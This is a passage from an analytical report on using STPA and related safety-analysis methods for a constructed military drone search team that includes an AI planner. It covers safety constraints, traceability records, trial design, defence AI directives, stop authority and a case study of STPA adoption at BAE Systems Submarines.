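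Another extension, STPA-SafeSec by Friedberg and colleagues, adds security constraints and connects the abstract control structure to physical equipment. This matters because two arrows drawn separately in a diagram may run through the same radio. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) reports a comparison by Wei on autonomous vehicles, in which STPA-Sec was stronger on sociotechnical aspects and CHASSIS focused more on what attackers might do. This suggests using STPA-Sec to find the dangerous states, then asking people with experience of attacks how they would combine and time their actions to cause those states. The same people should also examine each proposed defence, since an enemy will look for a way around it.

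### Suppliers, staff and contracts

Analysts often represent purchasing decisions, staffing and commercial dependence as a box labelled "organisation" or a short list of causes. Macrae's SOTEC framework describes them in more detail. The name stands for structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people know) and cultural sources of risk. He first developed it from 48 public reports on the Uber crash in Tempe, then extended it through 40 interviews with 35 people who developed, used, managed or regulated AI in English health care.

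Several of the problems they described have close parallels in the constructed drone team:

| Source of risk | Concern in health care | Constructed example |
|---|---|---|
| Failure cascade | A hospital reorganises care around an AI system and its supplier closes | P's supplier closes and no other planner works with the drones |
| Capability constraint | Managers use AI to save on staff instead of adding a safety check | One operator does the jobs of both M and V |
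| Competency limits | Health-service buyers lack the skills to specify AI systems | The contract sets an accuracy target but does not mention fog or trees |
| Regulatory void | A product has approval, but nobody oversees how a hospital introduces it | Each unit chooses its own settings for P's takeover |
| Competitive secrecy | A company keeps its test data private | The supplier will not disclose which images P got wrong |
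| Functionality hype | Suppliers exaggerate what their system can do | A demonstration in clear weather leads C to expect the same results in fog |

Macrae also pairs each problem with a source of resilience. For dependence on an AI system, the source is keeping other ways of doing the work, including low-technology ones. In the drone team, that would mean retaining people who can read images without P.

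The interviews took place between August 2019 and August 2021, before language models were in wide use, and some of the concerns were about what might happen. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, and a military version of the framework would need its own evidence. When Macrae adapted the framework from cars to hospitals, he added embedded biases and removed existential pressure because nobody he interviewed raised it. Interviews in defence might add frequent changes of posting or military secrecy. Macrae says the framework is not a complete picture of risk and should continue to develop.

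An analyst can use SOTEC to decide what to ask, but needs another kind of model to show how a problem builds up. Suppose the armed force in the constructed example has 12 people who can read drone images. Three leave each year, and the force used to train three replacements. After introducing P, it trains only one a year, so four years later it has 12 − 4 × 2 = 4 readers. If the supplier then gives six months' notice that it is ending support, and training takes a year, the force cannot replace the missing readers in time.

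Every command and feedback arrow in the team's control structure could remain intact throughout those four years. STPA could still identify "headquarters trains too few image readers" as an unsafe control action, but the analyst would need staffing figures and the contract terms to see when it becomes dangerous. Managers rarely keep this information with the safety documents, and some of it may be confidential. Even a rough calculation would show whether the notice period is shorter than the training time. If it is, the purchasing office can correct this before it signs the contract.

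### Can STPA cope with surprise?

In *STPD*, Harel (2026) says that STPA depends on identifying most of the hazardous scenarios, and the constraints that would prevent them, during design. He argues that this no longer works when AI components change, conditions evolve, and people and machines interpret the same situation differently. He also says the number of possible states grows too quickly for analysts to examine them all.

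One of his examples is a friendly-fire accident in Kandahar in 2001. Someone replaced the battery in a GPS unit, which reset the stored position from the target's coordinates to the unit's own. The unit's mode no longer matched what its users were trying to do, although the equipment had not broken.

Defenders of STPA can reply that a model need not predict every event to reveal a missing constraint. In the Kandahar case, an analyst could ask what happens if someone sends a friendly position as a target, and require the device to prevent or flag it, without having to think of the battery. That constraint would cover a reset from any cause. Similarly, "keep the minimum separation" applies however many states are possible. This answers his argument about numbers well, although the right constraint is easy to write after reading about the accident.

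The reply is weaker when a surprise involves something missing from the model. Suppose M discovers that P can answer questions in ordinary language and asks it where the helicopter should land. Nobody has listed "suggest a landing place" as a control action for P, and the constructed analysis does not list a crash on unsuitable ground as a loss. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a formal structure that helps analysts check their scenarios for gaps. Analysts can use it to find a missing cause for an action in the model, but it is less likely to help them find an action that nobody thought P would take.

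Harel's alternative, system-theoretic process design (STPD), would handle this case better. Designers define a limited number of operating scenarios, and all parts of the system share a record of which one is active. The system allows only actions that fit the active scenario. If its parts disagree or the situation fits no scenario, it switches to a restricted safe mode. P could not suggest a landing place during a search unless the designers had included that action.

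But designers also write Harel's scenarios in advance, so STPD relies on the same assumption he criticises. A safe mode may also be dangerous. If all the drones stopped and hovered, one might be in the helicopter's path, and nobody would be looking for the patrol. Harel acknowledges that the method depends on well-defined scenarios, does not solve the problems of cyber-attacks or faulty sensors, and still needs empirical validation.

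The two approaches could work together. STPA would set limits that apply in every situation, and checks during operation would detect when the team's assumptions no longer hold. The constructed team would also need a way to stop P, because a check is useful only if someone can act on the result.

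## Turning findings into requirements, trials and approval

In the constructed drone team, M's backup radio lets both M and P order a drone out of a sector, and one hazardous combination is that neither does. Suppose M clears a sector by opening a form and then sending the order. As soon as M opens the form, the software marks the sector "clearance in progress" for both M and P. The main link then fails before M sends the order. M thinks P has taken over the clearance, as it does with search tasks, and has already ordered the drone out. P's program skips any sector with that status because it treats the order as M's. The drone receives no order and stays in the sector where the helicopter is about to arrive.

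### Writing the constraint

The wording of a safety constraint affects which remedies designers consider. "M and P must not each assume that the other has sent the order" describes this scenario, and a designer could meet it by changing the status label. But the drone could still be in the way if M's radio had a flat battery or C never passed on the helicopter's route. A better constraint is "a drone must be outside any sector the helicopter enters, whatever orders the drone has received". It covers all these causes, and a tester can check it by measuring the distance between the two aircraft.

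The team also needs a constraint requiring someone to send a drone back once the helicopter has left. Otherwise, the measure meant to prevent a collision could leave the patrol unfound.

### Choosing a remedy

| Remedy in the constructed example | What changes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Display change | The map shows who sent the order and whether the drone has confirmed it | M is looking at another drone's images |
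| Authority rule | Only V clears sectors | V does not know the helicopter is coming |
| Automatic separation limit | Each drone receives the helicopter's position and moves away by itself | The position is old, missing or false |
| Training | M practises link failures and learns to check that the drone has moved | M is under pressure and forgets |

The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, ranks such remedies by preference. Designers should first try to eliminate the hazard, then reduce the risk through the design, then add safety devices, then add warnings, and only then rely on procedures and training. The scenario shows the reason for this ranking, since the display and the training both depend on M checking the drone, and M has little reason to check because M thinks the order has gone out.

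None of the four remedies in the table eliminates the hazard. C could eliminate it by keeping the helicopter outside the valley until the drones have found the patrol and left. The search would be over by then, so recalling the drones would have little downside. But if the wait added four minutes to the rescue of a badly wounded soldier, C might reasonably refuse. The next option would then be the automatic limit.

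To set the limit, the designers need to know how far away the helicopter must be when a drone starts to move:

d = s + v(a + t)

Here *s* is the minimum separation, *v* is the helicopter's approach speed, *a* is the age of its reported position, and *t* is the time the drone needs to get out of the way. With a separation of 500 metres, a speed of 50 metres per second, a position 5 seconds old and a drone that needs 20 seconds, *d* is 500 + 50 × 25 = 1,750 metres. If M first needs 40 seconds to notice the problem and send an order, *d* rises to 3,750 metres, and the drones would have to stop searching much earlier.

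Suppose the designers set the limit at 2,000 metres. That allows 1,500 / 50 = 30 seconds, of which the drone needs 20, so the helicopter's position can be at most 10 seconds old. If the position is older than this 10-second operating limit, C must keep the helicopter out until V confirms that the drones have left.

The automatic limit could cause new problems. Two drones might move into each other's path, or P might send a drone straight back. An enemy could also transmit a false helicopter position to drive the drones away from the patrol. The designers would need to run STPA on the change. They would probably still want V to be clearly responsible for the sector and to have a display that confirms the drones have left.

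### Recording where a requirement came from

Two years later, an engineer may want to relax the ten-second limit because drones keep leaving sectors for no obvious reason. The engineer needs to find out why the limit exists and what else depends on it, so the team needs a traceability record that links each requirement to the hazard behind it and the test that checks it.

| Record | Entry in the constructed example |
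|---|---|
| Hazard | H-1: a drone and the helicopter are closer together than the minimum separation |
| Unsafe combination | Neither M nor P orders a drone out of a sector that the helicopter is about to enter |
| Loss scenario | M's link fails before M sends the order, and "clearance in progress" hides the missing order |
| Constraint | A drone must be outside any sector the helicopter enters, whatever its orders |
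| Design change | Drones move away when the helicopter is within 2,000 metres |
| Test | Cut the link after M opens the form, and measure the smallest distance between the aircraft |
| Operating limit | The helicopter stays out if its reported position is more than 10 seconds old |

Kopeikin and colleagues propose a larger version of this record, with levels that run from the system's purpose through its concept and architecture to detailed design and operation. At each level, engineers record the environment, the design, the hazard analysis and the plan for checking the result. They can move down a level to see how the system meets an aim, or up a level to see why a feature exists. The record is meant to correct current practice, in which engineers analyse hardware, software and people separately and too late to influence the design.

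The record should also include the assumptions behind each entry, with the evidence for them and a sign that would show they are false:

| Assumption in the constructed example | Evidence | Sign that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The helicopter reports its position every 5 seconds | Equipment specification | Gaps in the drones' logs |
| A drone can get out of the way in 20 seconds | Test flights in moderate wind | Slower departures in service |
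| P does not send drones into a closed sector | Tests of P's current version | Any such task in P's log |
| V can see when a drone has left | Interviews and a simulator trial | V asks M where the drone is |

Each assumption also needs a named person who will act if the sign appears. The last column is a source of leading indicators, which are early warnings that the risk of an accident is growing. The *STPA Handbook* has a chapter on these indicators.

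For a learned planner, "P's current version" must be defined exactly. A US instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The instruction covers software that AI helps to write, not human-AI teams, but recording the same details for P would let the engineer identify which version was tested.

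### Trials that reproduce the problem

The trial software should cut M's link as soon as M opens the form, because a random cut would be a poor test of the constructed scenario. Suppose M takes 3 seconds to send the order after opening the form, and does this once in a ten-minute exercise. A random cut would fall within those 3 seconds in about one exercise in 200. Real drones can fly in this trial while a computer generates the helicopter's position, so nobody is at risk if the remedy fails.

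Trials should also expose the team to communication links that are slow, work in only one direction or recover halfway through an order. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) describes an invented case in which an operator sends an armed drone towards an enemy vehicle and lets it complete the attack by itself if the signal fails. The signal cuts out several hundred metres before the target. She cannot abort the attack or tell whether the drone is continuing, and learns the result from a teammate watching another drone's video. A trial that ended when the signal failed would miss these problems. It is also unclear what the drone would do if it lost its target, since it might look for another one and cannot tell friend from foe.

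The experimenter can overload operators by increasing the number of proposals and making some arrive together. The extra work should be realistic, such as battery warnings and changes to the search area, because an operator can easily ignore a meaningless task and still appear to cope. The experimenter can also pause the exercise and ask operators what each drone will do next, because trainees on the Norwegian Valkyrie course were unsure of this even when the fallback software worked.

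The AI errors need to be plausible, because rejecting a proposal to fly through a mountain would show little more than that M was paying attention. It would be better to use mistakes from P's own test records, such as marking foggy ground as searched, and mix them with correct proposals without telling M how many are wrong. Runs without errors are also needed to measure how often M rejects good proposals.

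If *n* independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Thirty clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 10%, and lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300. A computer can simulate the automatic limit thousands of times, although some real flights are needed to check the simulation. M, however, cannot experience 300 surprise link failures without coming to expect them, so the evidence for a display or a training course will usually be weaker than the evidence for an automatic limit. This is another reason to prefer the limit.

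### The Coast Guard's coordination plays

*Uncrewed Aerial System Integration in United States Coast Guard Search and Rescue* (2026) used STPA to identify safety constraints and operating requirements for flying drones alongside rescue helicopters, a problem similar to the drone team's. The researchers then wrote "plays", modelled on those in a sports playbook, to coordinate the aircraft in each phase of an operation. They simulated the plays in a range of conditions to see how well the aircraft searched and coordinated.

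They conclude that drones can make search and rescue more effective without increasing risk "when properly coordinated". That condition matters because many scenarios in a team analysis involve poor coordination. A simulation can show that a play works when everyone follows it, but researchers need trials with crews to find out how often people choose the wrong play or follow different ones.

The constructed team could have a pick-up play. C announces it, V clears the sector, and the helicopter waits at an agreed point until V confirms that the drones have gone. A lost confirmation would therefore delay the rescue but not cause a collision. A trial should still include a crew member who misses C's announcement.

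### Defence rules and guidance

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which binds the armed services, the combatant commands and the rest of the department. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, weapon safety rules and rules of engagement. In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) describes the directive's procedures as ensuring that weapons function as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow someone to terminate their use.

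It is uncertain which version of the directive applies in late 2026. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) dated the latest version to January 2023. On 5 June, presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was therefore 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department met it. Analysts should check the department's directives website and record which version they used.

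Gallego fears that a rushed update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Two former officials told Breaking Defense that they saw more continuity than change in the memorandum, and one said it emphasised the right things about testing and controllability. However, the safeguards will depend heavily on what the new directive contains.

The constructed drone team is unarmed, so a directive on weapon systems probably doesn't apply to it. That could change if the team sent P's detections to a missile battery. CSIS discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. If the directive did apply, termination would be a problem because nobody can order P to stop issuing tasks.

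The US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine's chapter on the future describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and possible future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This would move the person from in the loop to on the loop, though a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

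Other US documents have less force. In 2021, the Pentagon issued a memo with six principles for responsible AI, including verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers an October 2026 review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The GAO's director for the review emphasised that the memo is "not a department instruction". Officials from ten AI projects answered a survey, and four said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 are too few to show how common the problem is. The office that helps teach people about the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

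Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, on dependable AI in defence, is the central document in the UK. The Ministry of Defence published the first part in November 2024 as a directive for its own personnel, so it has more force than guidance. An analyst should confirm the current edition before citing a requirement. Boardman and McNeish quote a broader ministry policy that requires responsibility for using AI to rest on a clear statement of how people exercise control and where that control ends. The drone team's authority table could form part of that statement.

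The NATO work that Boardman and McNeish describe is research, and they say their paper does not represent UK policy. They present a framework by Verdiesen and colleagues that divides control into governance, sociotechnical and engineering layers, each before, during and after deployment. An analyst can use these nine boxes to look for gaps. In the constructed team, the box for governance after deployment is empty because nobody is required to review whether P's takeover rule worked. The European Defence Agency's drone case comes from a working group and is not binding either, but it is a useful source of test questions.

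### When to reopen the analysis, and who can stop

Approval applies to a particular AI system, crew and mission. The people who grant it should decide in advance which changes will reopen the analysis:

| Change in the constructed example | What to check again |
|---|---|
| The supplier releases a new version of P | The tests of P, and any finding that depends on its behaviour |
| One person takes over both M's and V's jobs | The authority table and the workload trials |
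| An allied helicopter joins and reports its position every 30 seconds | The separation limit, which assumes a position at most 10 seconds old |
| The team moves from a dry valley to a snowy one | P's detection rate and the drones' speed in the new conditions |
| A missile battery starts using P's detections | The list of losses, the boundary and the legal review |

Boardman and McNeish also recommend reassessing AI systems when an organisation connects them to others, and monitoring for unintended behaviour. For example, P and an allied planner might each pass their own tests and still send drones into the same sector.

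Without a list like this, people may disagree about whether a change matters. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that a US memo of 28 September 2026 on counter-drone systems forbids the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. The memo also tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the system. That is reasonable when enemy drones are attacking, because delay can also kill people. But if a similar rule covered the constructed team, a supplier could call a retrained P the same system, and nobody would test it in fog.

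The memo also allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. For the constructed team, an interim approval might permit flights only in clear weather, with P's takeover switched off, until the fog and link trials are complete. Someone would then have to make sure crews did not treat the interim approval as permanent.

Some changes happen unannounced, so the team also needs to watch for trends. Suppose the automatic separation limit moved drones away twice in 100 flying hours during trials, and nine times in the next 100 hours. If the underlying rate were still two per 100 hours, a count of nine or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such periods. The cause might be a change in the helicopter's routes, a fault in the tracker or crews who have begun to rely on the limit. A fall to zero would also deserve attention, because someone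 may have switched the limit off. In the Government Accountability Office's survey, three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment.

Monitoring also requires someone with the authority to stop operations. C can end the constructed team's search, V can recall the drones, and the helicopter crew can refuse to enter the valley. To close the remaining gap, the designers could give V a switch that cuts P's connection to the drones without going through P's software. Any crew member should be able to ask V to use it, but only C should allow P to reconnect, after finding out what went wrong. Stopping P also interrupts the search, so the crew should practise continuing without P, or they may hesitate to use the switch.

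### Eighteen months at BAE Systems Submarines

Introducing a method like STPA to a large organisation can take much longer than a single analysis. *STPA Adoption in a Large Defence Organisation* (Poole, 2026) describes the first 18 months of adoption at BAE Systems Submarines in the UK. The company produced no formal STPA outputs in that time, yet Poole calls the effort "one of the most valuable things we've done".

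Over 12 months, 30 volunteers in three groups took a two-day course and then did a project. The training was meant to prepare them to contribute to an analysis under supervision, not to lead one. Poole found that participants needed to know about submarines and be able to think about whole systems, so the company had to select them more carefully. The projects had to be small, useful and separate from the live programme. Some people learned the method but did not go on to use it.

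A practice analysis covered the air inside a submarine, using public data to avoid security restrictions. One unsafe control action it identified was the controller starting oxygen production when the submarine cannot circulate the oxygen well enough. The work also led to a new hazard list for the whole submarine programme, which Poole considers an unexpected benefit. The old list included "failure to produce oxygen", which covers one fault in one system. The new entry, "O₂ concentration exceeds acceptable limits", describes a dangerous state whatever causes it. "Is outside acceptable limits" would be clearer, since too little oxygen is also dangerous. Engineers can use the new list with fault trees and failure modes analysis, even if they never use STPA.

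Poole also describes the difficulties. The method is hard to learn, and one poor application could turn colleagues against it. The design work involves many people in different places and will continue for decades, while secrecy limits what the company can share with outsiders. The company had not yet connected STPA to its hazard log or its other safety management systems.

The account is one employee's view, without measurements, and Poole lists how to measure success among the open questions. The new hazard list is a change that other people can inspect, although the company might have achieved it with a short workshop. Starting with training and expert support addresses two of the causes that auditors found behind the failed US government project. However, the approach may be too slow for AI. If the constructed team's supplier released an update every two weeks, P would go through 39 versions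 in 18 months.
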